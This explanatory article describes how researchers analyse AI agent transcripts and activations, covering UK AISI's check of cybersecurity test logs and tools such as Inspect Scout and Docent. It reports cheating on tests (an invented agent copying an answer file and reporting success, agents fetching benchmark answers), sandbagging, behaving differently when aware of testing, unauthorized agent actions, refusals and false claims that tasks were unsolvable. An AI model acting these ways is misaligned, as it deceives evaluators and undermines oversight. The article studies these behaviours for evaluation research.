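# Analysing very large volumes of AI transcripts and internal data to learn how new systems reason, what they can do and where they fail

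## What is recorded about an AI system and how large the records are

Log analysis is the systematic study of the records that AI systems leave when developers train them, evaluators test them and people use them. The records include the text a system received and produced, the commands it ran and, for researchers with access to the network, the intermediate numbers it computed. Researchers use them to find out how a new system gets its results, what it can do and where it fails. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as turning unstructured data into structured data. The result is often a table with a row for each attempt at a task and a column for each thing the researchers wanted to know about it.

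Early tests of language models graded one answer to one question, and a person could read all the answers. Current systems take hundreds of steps on a task, and the log of a single attempt can be longer than a novel, so programs and other AI models do most of the reading.

### Tokens, agents and transcripts

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, has about 256,000 (*Gemma 2* technical report, 2024). Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the step. On its own, a model cannot open a file or visit a web page.

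An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The program around the model, called the scaffold, gives it the task and checks its output for tool calls. A tool call is a request, in a fixed format, to do something such as run a command or fetch a web page. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating this until the model finishes or reaches a limit. One attempt at one task is a run, and the log of a run is a transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for a run and lists "trace" and "trajectory" as other names for a transcript.

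In an invented example of such a log, the model is told to add up the March orders in sales.csv and write the total to answer.txt. It writes in its reasoning that it should look at the folder first, then runs `ls` on the command line. The scaffold returns three file names: sales.csv, notes.txt and expected_answer.txt. The model then reasons that the expected answer is already there and that copying it is quicker than doing the sum. It runs `cp expected_answer.txt answer.txt`, gets an empty reply and ends with a message that the March total is now in answer.txt. A grading script finds that the file matches the correct total and records a pass.

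That transcript is perhaps 150 tokens long. The closing message is accurate and the file is correct, but the agent never added anything up. This can be seen in the `cp` command and the reasoning before it. Such reasoning is called the chain of thought, and companies often hide it from their users. Closing messages can also be false. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

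Even this small log would be hard to judge without the full instruction. If the task had allowed the agent to use any file in the folder, the copying would have been legitimate. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent's instructions come from the test, the scaffold and the model's provider, so reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can take real effort.

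### Four kinds of record

Test transcripts are the easiest to study, because each comes with a known task and a score. Evaluators run a system on a set of tasks called a benchmark. They usually run each task several times, since the same model takes different paths on different runs, so the number of transcripts grows quickly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compared many agents on common benchmarks, used a language model to read 2,184 transcripts from 48 pairings of a model with a scaffold. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for analysing transcripts, reports that a single one can have hundreds of thousands of tokens. The roughly 1,300 transcripts used in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) often ran to many millions of tokens each.

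Training produces transcripts of the same form. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust the network so that whatever behaviour scored highly becomes more likely. Every attempt produces a log that includes the chain of thought, and normally only the developer holds it. If copying expected_answer.txt earns a high score, the model will copy more often, and a developer who reads the logs can catch the habit before release.

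Conversations with users have no grader and no reference answer, and privacy limits who may read them. Analysts have to infer what users wanted from what they typed. According to Dubois and colleagues, analysts also need to know the setting: whether users knew they were being recorded, what hidden instructions the company gave the model, and which safety filters were on. Still, conversations are the only one of the four kinds of record that shows ordinary use, including behaviour that few benchmarks test, such as how a chatbot flatters its users or replies to somebody in a crisis.

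Activations are lists of numbers rather than text, and nobody can read them by eye. As a network processes a token, each layer computes such lists and passes them to the next layer; an activation is the list at one point in the network for one token. Software normally discards these numbers right after using them, so researchers have to arrange to keep them, and outsiders can do so only if the developer has released the network itself. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) recorded activations at three places in each layer of two Gemma 2 models.

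### What a pass rate leaves out

Evaluators usually summarise a test as a pass rate, which has two common versions. A task passes under pass@k if at least one of k runs succeeds, and under pass^k only if all k succeed. A system that succeeds on 75% of runs has a 98% chance of at least one success in three runs and a 42% chance of three successes. The choice of version matters a good deal to a business, but both reduce a run of several hundred steps to a yes or no.

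That reduction hides faults in the test itself. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent staffs an airline's service desk. The agent talks to a customer played by a second model, looks things up in a database and has to follow a written policy. The researchers searched the results of 13 models for tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. They then gave language models the full log and the reference answer, without the score, and asked whether the run deserved a pass. They also checked each task by hand.

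Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had a reference answer that conflicted with the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score without any agent improving. The two averages imply that agents scored under 2% on the faulty tasks, so removing them halved the number of tasks but took away almost no successes. Anyone who had read the first average as the share of tasks these systems handle reliably would have underestimated that share by a factor of two. Because the method starts from tasks with scores near zero, it can also pick out tasks that are merely hard, and the check by hand has to separate these from the faulty ones. Another group had already found many of the same faults, which supports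 the results. Anthropic similarly advises its customers that, with current models, a task that fails on every one of many runs is most often broken.

Pass rates also count refusals as failures. If a model declines a hacking task because its developer trained it to decline, the pass rate does not show an evaluator whether the model could have done the task.

Cheating inflates the score. Kirgis and colleagues list coding agents that copied their solutions from later versions of the project's code, and web-browsing agents that went to the page where the benchmark's answers were stored. Scores can also be too low. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem on which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the grader marked it as a failure.

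Models can also work differently without it affecting their scores. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, notes that one of two models with similar pass rates may be more prone to disruptive actions or to misreporting its progress. On τ-Bench Airline, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but a persistent simulated customer talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often as Gemini. That comparison rests on 13 tasks, so the factor of four is rough. In one test, OpenAI's chain of thought for o3 showed the model considering whether to underperform on purpose, but it then answered honestly, so the answer alone didn't reveal that it had considered this.

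Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection that only results count by arguing that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere. An agent that finds an unforeseen shortcut has shown some ability, and a firm that wants its orders added up may not care how it gets the total. But the shortcut in the invented run would not work for that firm, because a folder of real orders contains no expected_answer.txt.

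### The size of text and the size of activations

As a rule of thumb, a token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, so a terabyte (a trillion bytes) holds roughly 250 billion tokens. Four tokens make about three words, and a steady reader reads about 250 words a minute. At that speed, someone who read for a full working year of 2,000 hours would read about 40 million tokens, or 160 megabytes.

Activations take up far more space than tokens. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in its family, has 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) lists it as having 26 layers and an embedding size of 2,304, which is the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. At 2 bytes per number, one activation takes 2,304 × 2 = 4,608 bytes, or about 4.6 kilobytes, while the token that produced it takes 4 bytes.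 Recording activations at a single point in the network therefore takes more than a thousand times as much space as recording the tokens.

| Amount of text | Tokens | Size as text | Time for one person to read | Activations at one point in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long transcript | 100,000 | 0.4 megabytes | 5 hours | 0.46 gigabytes |
| A working year of reading | 40 million | 160 megabytes | 1 year | 184 gigabytes |
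| A billion tokens | 1 billion | 4 gigabytes | 25 years | 4.6 terabytes |
| A terabyte of text | 250 billion | 1 terabyte | 6,250 years | 1,150 terabytes |

Transcripts take too long to read well before they become hard to store, but activations quickly become a storage problem. Assuming an average of 100,000 tokens each, the 2,184 transcripts of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* would take up less than a gigabyte as text, and one person would need five and a half years to read them. Running the same text through Gemma 2 2B and saving the activations at one point in the model would produce a terabyte of data.

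Recording one point is rarely enough. Three points in each of 26 layers make 78, which takes about 360 terabytes per billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues also stored each number in 4 bytes, which doubles the figure. For the larger Gemma 2 9B, they needed about 100 tebibytes to store 8 billion tokens at a single point (a tebibyte is about a tenth larger than a terabyte). Across the whole project they saved about 20 pebibytes, each 1,024 tebibytes. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes for the project's successor, Gemma Scope 2.

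Anyone with the text and the network can recompute the activations, so they don't have to be stored. Lieberum and colleagues stored theirs because they wanted to train many small networks on the same data. They estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They expect recomputing to be better when disk space is short or when researchers know beforehand exactly what they will train.

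### The basic operations

Counting covers anything a program can identify without interpreting it, such as messages, tokens, error codes and passes. It takes very little compute, and researchers can use the results to decide where to look. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut.

Pattern search finds every transcript that contains a given string or a string of a given form. It works well for fixed error messages and badly for anything that people or models can phrase in many ways. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals in cybersecurity tests by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few, but they also found clear refusals without any of those terms when they read transcripts by hand, and the phrasing differed between model generations.

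Embedding turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Clustering then groups similar lists without anyone defining the groups beforehand.

Researchers can give a language model a transcript with a question or a rubric (a written procedure for deciding whether the transcript shows some behaviour) and record its answer. This method copes with varied wording but introduces new kinds of error. Dubois and colleagues warn that the model sometimes starts to carry out the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and sometimes reports content that is plainly not there. They advise making the model cite the passage it relies on.

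Sampling for human review means choosing some transcripts, at random or by a rule, for a person to read. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cautions that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. For example, someone who reads 100 transcripts drawn at random has a 90% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in one run in a thousand. A rule can improve the odds if it selects transcripts that are more likely to contain the behaviour. For agents, Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling runs that hit a limit or met tool errors, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

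## The UK AI Security Institute's check of 6,390 test transcripts

In October 2025 UK AISI published an early attempt to check a full set of its own test results by analysing the transcripts. Nine models had each attempted each of 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many over 10,000 words long. The institute keeps the tasks private and replaced the models' names with codes. A1 to A4 come from one developer and B1 to B5 from another, with higher numbers for newer models.

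The developers released these models between February 2024 and May 2025, and much stronger systems have since replaced them, so the findings about particular models are out of date. The method is still useful because it relies mostly on reading, counting and searching, and because the team used what it found at each step to decide what to check next.

### The test and its scores

The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an attacker has to get past computer security to find a hidden string of text, the flag. They ranged from novice to expert level. The agent worked on an isolated Linux machine with five tools. One ran Python code, one ran shell commands, and two turned compiled programs into more readable code. The fifth, called "submit", checked whether a proposed flag was correct, and the agent could use it without limit. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, when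 the transcript exceeded the amount of text the model could take in, or when the model had used 2.5 million tokens.

The scaffold followed ReAct, a common design in which each message from the model can contain hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call. If a message contained no tool call, the scaffold inserted a standard prompt to continue, so the model could not end a run by giving up.

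The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024 solved. The team wanted to know whether hidden faults had distorted these scores and what the models had done in their runs.

### Reading failed runs

The team began by reading a sample of failed runs from ten tasks. They looked for software faults and for signs that a model could have done better with a different setup.

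B4 and B5 refused some tasks outright or set off warnings about the developer's usage policy. B4 often typed its refusal into the submit tool, so the scaffold checked it as if it were a flag. A1, B2 and B3 started work and then stopped, saying that the task was impossible, asking the user for help or telling the user what to do next. A4 kept switching between approaches, and B1 repeated the same tool calls and remarks.

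This reading produced a list of suspected problems but no figures for how common they were. It also covered only failed runs, so it could help find scores that were too low but not runs that passed by cheating.

### Counting messages and tool calls

The second step relied on counting, so it could cover all 6,390 transcripts. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages. Those with fewer than 100 tended to be successes, since a run stops once the agent finds the flag. The team also looked for transcripts with fewer than two model messages, which would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken grader, and found none.

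Unusually, about 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long. The team found that 95% of the model's messages in these transcripts were variants of a single sentence apologising that it could not comply. B4 usually sent them through the submit tool, which only tests a flag. It called submit some 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

The test's rules probably explain why the refusals went on for so long. According to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter summary of the study, the instructions required models to call a tool on every turn. If B4 had apologised in plain text, the scaffold would have prompted it to continue. When it apologised through the submit tool, the scaffold reported a wrong flag, and there was no limit on wrong flags.

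The team measured each model's tool-call rate, which is the share of its messages that contain a tool call. A model that follows the scaffold's instructions perfectly scores 100%. B4 scored close to that because its refusals were also tool calls, so it appeared to be working well. An evaluator who checked only this rate would have passed B4, the model with the most serious fault. The problem was visible in the lengths of the transcripts and in which tool B4 was calling.

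### What the refusals did to B4's score

Because pass rates count refusals as failures, UK AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had not attempted, and that the model might have scored much higher without the refusals.

The size of the distortion depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks, and the study gives only partial evidence on this. The headline score counts a task as solved if at least one of its ten attempts succeeds. If B4 had refused at random, with a 30% chance each time, the probability of it refusing all ten attempts at a given task would be about six in a million. Almost every task would have had several real attempts, and the score would have fallen only a little. If B4 had refused every attempt at the same 30% of tasks, about 21 tasks would have counted as unsolved without the model having tried them.

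There is some evidence that the refusals were concentrated in certain tasks. The team plotted one failed attempt at each of ten tasks that no model had solved, and on seven of them B4 hardly used the shell or Python. But choosing unsolved tasks makes refusals more likely to appear, so these ten are weak evidence about the other 61.

This kind of error is dangerous for a body that tests whether models could help attackers, because a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse, may reveal a skill that the model seemed to lack. The study does not show whether a jailbreak or different instructions would have overcome B4's refusals.

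### Giving up, missing tool calls and unused reasoning

The counts also confirmed less obvious problems that the reviewers had noticed in other models. A1, B2 and B3 wrote a median of nearly 1,000 characters of commentary per message, compared with 100 or fewer for the rest. On the ten unsolved tasks, their long messages became more common as a run went on, and the models tended to stop calling tools where those messages appeared.

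In many of these messages, the model gave up. A1 began one with "My dearest friend" and explained at length that it could not continue without certain program files. B2 thanked the user for taking part and said goodbye. The scaffold's standard reply to a message without a tool call told the model to carry on.

B1, B2 and B3 all had tool-call rates below 75%, and according to AISI's summary, two of the nine agents were below 50%. Each missing call triggered another prompt to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the transcript, and the clutter may have made the model's work worse. The team thought rewording the instructions might raise the rates, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the models and how much from the scaffold. B1 also used 80% of its tool calls to submit guesses. Newer models guessed less often, even though they solved more tasks.

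The team also checked how much the models used reasoning. It had set reasoning to "high" for the four reasoning models, A3, A4, B4 and B5, and allowed up to 4,096 reasoning tokens per message. B4 and B5 produced about as many reasoning tokens as ordinary output tokens, but A3 and A4 produced hardly any. The team did not establish why. The scores of A3 and A4 therefore reflect their performance largely without reasoning, even though it was turned on.

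### Searching for phrases and asking another model

In the third step, the team tested specific suspicions, starting with keyword searches. The sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's. A usage-policy warning appeared in 31% of B5's. Keyword search worked well here because these models often refused in the same words. Dubois and colleagues later found it less effective on models that phrased their refusals in many ways.

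Models don't use a fixed phrase when they give up, so the team used a language model, GPT-4.1, as a scanner. In each query, the team gave it one message from a transcript and one statement, such as that the task can't be solved with the information provided, and asked whether the message contained that statement or an equivalent. The team had first tried giving it whole transcripts, but found the results more reliable when it read one message at a time.

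On the ten unsolved tasks, B1, B2 and B3 declared the task unsolvable, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages. The scans also showed that A1 occasionally refused on several tasks, a problem the reviewers had not listed for it.

Scanning ten failed runs from each of the nine models cost about £30 per statement, or £300 in all. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement. The actual cost would probably be lower, since failed runs are usually the longest.

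The two newest models, A4 and B5, almost never triggered the scanner. For B5 this is weak evidence of good behaviour, because more than three quarters of its commentary messages were empty and GPT-4.1 had instructions to mark an empty message as not containing the statement. The scanner also did not read tool calls or hidden reasoning, but the keyword search had found many refusals and policy warnings in B5's transcripts.

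### Limits of the study

UK AISI acknowledges most of the check's weaknesses. The reviewers had no fixed protocol for reading transcripts, so they did not systematically record which problems were present or absent. They also did not sample transcripts in a way that would let them put a statistical bound on how common a problem was. The scans covered only some of the transcripts and assessed each message in isolation. The team spot-checked some of the scanner's answers but did not measure its error rate, and it presents the scan results as accurate "for readability".

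The most reliable findings are therefore those that did not depend on a model's judgement, such as transcript lengths, tool counts and exact phrases. The figure of 20% to 60% for giving up could be too high or too low by an unknown amount. The team also did not fix the faults and rerun the tests, so the study shows that some scores were unreliable but does not give corrected ones. Outsiders cannot do this either, because the tasks are private and the model names are coded.

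Most of the targeted checks also followed up something that a person had already noticed. The team suggests that a better scanner might itself propose features to look for, as Docent, a tool from Transluce, partly does. The institute recommends that evaluators, itself included, actively look for evidence that a test has gone wrong, use several methods, and publish the results of these checks next to the scores.

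### Inspect Scout and later practice

The institute has since worked with a group called Meridian Labs to develop Inspect Scout, a general open-source tool for this kind of work. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduces the tool, and the release notes from Meridian Labs (2026) date its first version to 11 December 2025. Other evaluators use it too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, explains in *Running scans* how to run Scout scans on its evaluation platform.

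A researcher using Scout writes a scanner, which can be a list of text patterns or a question for a language model. Scout applies it to thousands of transcripts in parallel and returns a table of results. Scout also includes ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and calls to tools that don't exist.

Several of Scout's features deal with weaknesses of the 2025 study. A scanner can read a whole transcript, including tool calls, and since March 2026 Scout has automatically split transcripts that are too long for the scanning model. The model explains each result and links to the messages it relied on, so a person can check the result without searching through 800 messages. Meridian Labs' *Workflow* notes that sending queries in batches typically halves the price, although results can take up to a day.

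Scout also lets researchers check a scanner against human labels, which the 2025 team did only informally. A person reads some transcripts and records the answer the scanner should give for each. Scout then compares the two sets of answers and calculates the scanner's recall (the share of real cases it found), its precision (the share of its flags that were correct) and F1, which combines the two.

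Its main summary figure is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of clean transcripts that the scanner correctly left unflagged. Plain accuracy is misleading when the behaviour is rare. If one transcript in 100 contains a refusal, a scanner that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. Meridian Labs' *Validation* describes the labelled set as "a rough heuristic" for seeing how changes to a prompt affect the results, which is a more modest aim than estimating a scanner's error rates on new transcripts.

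Dubois and colleagues, several of them from the institute, used Scout to build a refusal scanner for cybersecurity tests. It sorts runs into four categories:

- no refusal
- partial refusal, where the agent refuses something but still makes real progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, where it refuses throughout and never tries

On 400 labelled samples, the scanner reached an F1 of 0.998 for detecting whether a refusal had occurred, and it chose the right category 99.0% of the time. These scores are high, but a single researcher labelled the samples. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanning model in one sentence and credits the result to Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model produced the scores.

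While reviewing the results, Dubois and colleagues noticed agents that had abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable or the environment was broken. A1, B2 and B3 had done much the same in the earlier study. The team widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this behaviour and reran the scanner on the same labelled samples. Such a test can overstate a scanner's accuracy, because its designers have already adjusted it to those examples. Since January 2026, Scout has let users split their labels into one set for development and another for the final test.

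The institute has also used an automated monitor to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a check of more than 2,700 transcripts from past tests. The monitor found no chain of thought in which a model stated an intention to underperform, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently.

AISI cautions that models may be sandbagging in ways its monitor cannot detect, and its experiments support this. When researchers told a larger model to underperform on a complex task that involved using tools, their monitors became less accurate, possibly because deliberate failures were hard to distinguish from honest mistakes. The check of past transcripts is therefore better evidence against openly stated sandbagging than against sandbagging in general.

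More recently, the institute has reported what agents did as a finding in itself. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

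## How Docent searches and sorts agent transcripts

UK AISI relied on people to notice most problems first. Transluce built Docent to help researchers find problems in thousands of transcripts when they do not yet know what is wrong. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) announced the first version, released in March 2025. A user loads a set of transcripts, along with any scores and reference solutions, and language models read them.

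Docent can summarise each agent run, listing the main steps, mistakes and surprises with a link to where each occurred. It can also search all the transcripts for anything that fits a description in ordinary language, and cluster the results. Users can intervene in a run to test why something happened. Docent saves snapshots of the agent's virtual machine during the run, so they can go back to an earlier point, change something and let the agent continue.

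### From a question to a passage

The team tried Docent on transcripts of GPT-4o attempting InterCode, a set of capture-the-flag tasks below university level. They wondered whether the model had become sidetracked in some failed runs, so they searched for cases where GPT-4o had done something completely irrelevant to the task. Docent used a language model to check each transcript and returned ten examples in which GPT-4o had got stuck and begun to write gibberish.

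One of them was a run at Task 83. Docent described the model's output as "pseudo-technical jargon" and linked to block 11 of the transcript, where the researchers found that GPT-4o had stopped submitting code and was writing about "chestnut facts". In a later block it recommended programming environments with "ultrabrook ideals".

Nobody would have thought to search for chestnuts. The link to the passage matters as much as the hit, because a person can read the passage in a minute and judge whether the description is fair. The count of ten is less reliable, because Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Docent's summaries often contain false positives, and reading only the hits won't reveal the cases that the search missed. Inspect Scout, released nine months later, lets users measure both kinds of error against human labels.

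A search can return hundreds of hits, so Docent sorts them into categories. For each hit, it writes a short description of how the transcript matches the query. A large language model reads these descriptions and proposes categories, and a smaller model assigns each description to one of them. Docent then adjusts the categories to minimize overlap and leave few hits out. Because the categories depend on the query, a user can start with a broad query and follow it with a narrower one. On InterCode, the team first clustered the reasons GPT-4o got stuck and saw that many runs had called programs that were not installed. They then clustered the names of the missing programs.

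### Fixing the test and changing the run

GPT-4o first attempted each of 79 InterCode tasks five times and solved 68.6% of the runs. Guided by the clusters, the team installed eight system packages and six Python packages, gave the agent network access and ran the tasks again. The solve rate rose to 78%.

Transluce credits the rise to the packages alone in its short announcement, but the full list of changes also includes the network connection. At least one task required the agent to download a program, and GPT-4o solved it reliably once it had that connection. The gain therefore came from the two changes together, and amounts to about 37 more successes in 395 runs. With this many runs, luck would typically shift the difference between the two rates by at most three percentage points, so the improvement is very probably real.

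The researchers manually reviewed the eleven tasks that still had no successes and found that four were broken. One had a mistake in the reference answer, two required viewing an image, which the scaffold did not support, and one required naming the owner of an internet address that had since changed owners. Without those four, the solve rate is about 82%, more than 13 percentage points above the original figure.

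The team then used interventions on the seven tasks that were sound, and GPT-4o solved five of them. The amount of help varied. On Task 71 the agent had found a file named "hidden" inside a PowerPoint document and ignored it, and pointing it to the file was enough. On Task 79 the researchers edited the agent's code three times, because the agent kept using variables that did not carry over from one piece of code to the next. On Task 70 they suggested a tool and then hinted at the part of the disk where the flag was, which gave away much of the answer. Success after a reminder suggests that a slightly better scaffold could have solved the task, though the evidence for this is much weaker when the agent was given a hint about the answer.

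Interventions can also test whether a suspicious detail affected the result. On Cybench, a harder set of hacking tasks, a search for unintended shortcuts found a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had read the flag in a configuration file left on the machine by accident. The team removed the flag from the tool's output and resumed the run, and Claude failed to solve the task in ten attempts.

AgentHarm tests whether agents will help with harmful requests. In one run, Claude tried to open a missing file, and the error message contained the folder name "harmful_tools". Claude then refused the user's request to plagiarise a short story. When Meng and colleagues shortened the folder name to "tools", Claude complied. The refusal depended on a clue that the request was part of a test, although it had looked like a safe response to the request itself. Models can refuse a request on one run and comply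 on the next, and the researchers do not report how often they repeated this comparison.

### Turning a vague idea into a rubric

A model can judge fairly easily whether an agent called a missing program, but sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is much harder to judge. A speaker from Transluce points out in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that even people find it difficult to agree on a definition. According to Transluce's *Rubric Refinement*, language models also read rubrics literally and inconsistently, and often focus on a phrase in a way its author did not intend.

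Docent users draft the rubric in a conversation with a language model called the refinement agent. The user types a rough description of the behaviour, and the agent reads a sample of the transcripts, then writes a draft rubric and questions about ambiguous cases. The user replies, the agent revises the rubric, and they repeat this until it captures what the user meant. Users can also label some transcripts by hand, and the agent then revises the rubric to correct the cases where applying it gives a different result from the user's label.

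Suppose the user of a coding agent insists that a function is correct. In one transcript the agent agrees, and the function is correct. In another it praises the function and then fixes a bug in it. In a third it points out the bug, but when the user objects, it withdraws the point without any new evidence. Most people would call the withdrawal sycophantic, but they might disagree about the praise. A workable rubric could require the judge to find the user's opinion, check whether the agent had evidence against it, and record a match only if the agent dropped or hid that evidence.

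Transluce's *Rubrics and Judges* describes the finished product as a decision procedure with a fixed list of permitted labels, such as "match" and "no match". The judge also writes an explanation, and the user can require it to cite passages in the transcript. Docent runs the judge on every transcript and counts the matches.

Refinement brings the judge closer to one user's idea of the behaviour. Two teams that disagree about whether praise counts as sycophancy will get different rates from the same transcripts, so a rate means little unless the team publishes the rubric with it. Transluce no longer recommends refinement as the main way to use Docent. A coding agent now drafts the instructions for the judge, and the user reviews and revises them as part of a larger plan.

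### Separating database queries from reading

Coding agents such as Claude Code can carry out a whole analysis of transcripts from a single request. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that these agents may parse the data wrongly, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that support a misleading story. The final report would not show these problems, and the agent's own log is tedious to check. Transluce's solution, published in June 2026, has the coding agent write its analysis as a short program with two kinds of step.

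A query step selects, groups or counts records with a restricted form of SQL, the standard language for databases. It doesn't use a language model and gives the same result each time on the same data. A reading step passes the results of a query to a language model along with a prompt, and the model returns text or a label, with citations to the material it received.

Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives an example with four steps:

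1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A small model reads each transcript separately and writes one or two sentences on any mistakes the agent made.
3. A query collects the 100 summaries into a single list.
4. A larger model reads the list and sorts the mistakes into five to ten categories.

The whole analysis takes 101 calls to a language model. Docent shows the plan on a web page, where the user can inspect the queries and prompts and optionally approve each reading step before it runs.

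In Transluce's demonstration, Claude Code looked for cheating on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent software fixes. The query selected 200 passing runs in order of their identifiers, and a model then scored each run for suspicious behaviour. Docent generates identifiers at random, so these runs amount to a random sample of those that passed. Anyone who reads the query can confirm that nobody hand-picked the runs and that a cheating rate calculated from them would apply only to passing runs.

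The reading steps are harder to check. A sceptic can open the citations to see whether the passages support the label. Rerunning the plan does not show whether the model would give the same answer twice, because Docent reuses stored results for any step that has not changed. A fully recorded plan can also contain a badly framed question. Transluce cautions that a model asked to compare two transcripts will probably produce a difference even if none exists. It advises having the model assess one thing in each transcript, such as the time spent exploring files, and then comparing the results.

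An earlier investigation, of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark, combined the two kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* describes each task as a folder containing an instruction, an isolated software environment and a test script. OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on the same scaffold. The agent's instructions, which Transluce publishes, were to find the tasks on which the newer model did worse on average, compare its failed runs with the older model's successes, and check whether avoiding the failures had affected the result.

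Transluce summarises the findings on a recruitment page, 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. GPT-5.1 Codex timed out in 49% of its runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%. The system prompt never mentioned a time limit. Transluce concludes that GPT-5.1 Codex, the newer model, scored lower because of the time-outs and was not less capable.

A program can count time-outs, so those rates are reliable, but the claim that time-outs lowered the score is less certain. Time-outs rose by 20 points while the score fell by 6.5, so either many of the extra time-outs were in runs that would have failed anyway, or the newer model made up for them by doing better on other runs. Rerunning the benchmark with a longer time limit would show how much the limit lowered the score. Terminal-Bench is now at version 3.0, and the best models scored about 34% on the 74 tasks in its first release.

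### What Docent found in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard logs

Transluce chose the examples above to demonstrate its own tool. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* is a larger test by outside researchers, who ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, at a cost of about $40,000. They published every log. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, which would take one person more than 60 working years to read.

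The main rubric results cover 1,634 transcripts, about 8% of the runs. The transcripts came from 36 combinations of model and scaffold on three benchmarks: AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of published papers). The rubrics covered failures to follow instructions, failed tool calls, self-correction, checking of results, obstacles in the environment and shortcuts.

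Many of the judge's findings concerned the test setup. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as false. Some models therefore submitted their reasons for abstaining, which the grader counted as a wrong answer. AssistantBench's instructions also prohibited guessing, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it was unsure it had enough evidence.

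The most serious fault was in τ-Bench Airline. The official scaffold showed the agent a few worked examples, and the researchers found through log analysis that some were real tasks from the benchmark. They had already paid for the full set of runs by then, but they excluded that scaffold from their results.

On failed tasks in AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction more than 60% of the time. Agents on SciCode and CORE-Bench had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they solved the task. In eight cases an agent found the reference answer online. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, which scores the same under a pass rate as leaving the answer blank.

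Agents that corrected an error midway were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, and those that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely. Some of the link between checking and success would exist even if checking did no good, because an easy task leaves more room for checking and an agent that never reaches a candidate answer has nothing to check. These figures alone therefore don't show that developers should train agents to check more. It is also unclear how much the obstacles contribute to failure, because an agent may meet a crashing browser and then fail for another reason. An intervention like Docent's could test whether adding the check or removing the obstacle changes the outcome.

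The researchers checked the rubrics by reading a sample of the transcripts that Docent had flagged. This let them estimate what share of the flags were correct, but not how many cases Docent missed, so the eight reference answers found online may be an undercount.

### Testing an explanation on new tasks

A Docent intervention changes a single run, so it doesn't show whether the agent would make the same mistake on other tasks. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) tests this by building new tasks around a suspected weakness. It starts from 14 tasks in 10 benchmarks and tests 22 combinations of model and scaffold.

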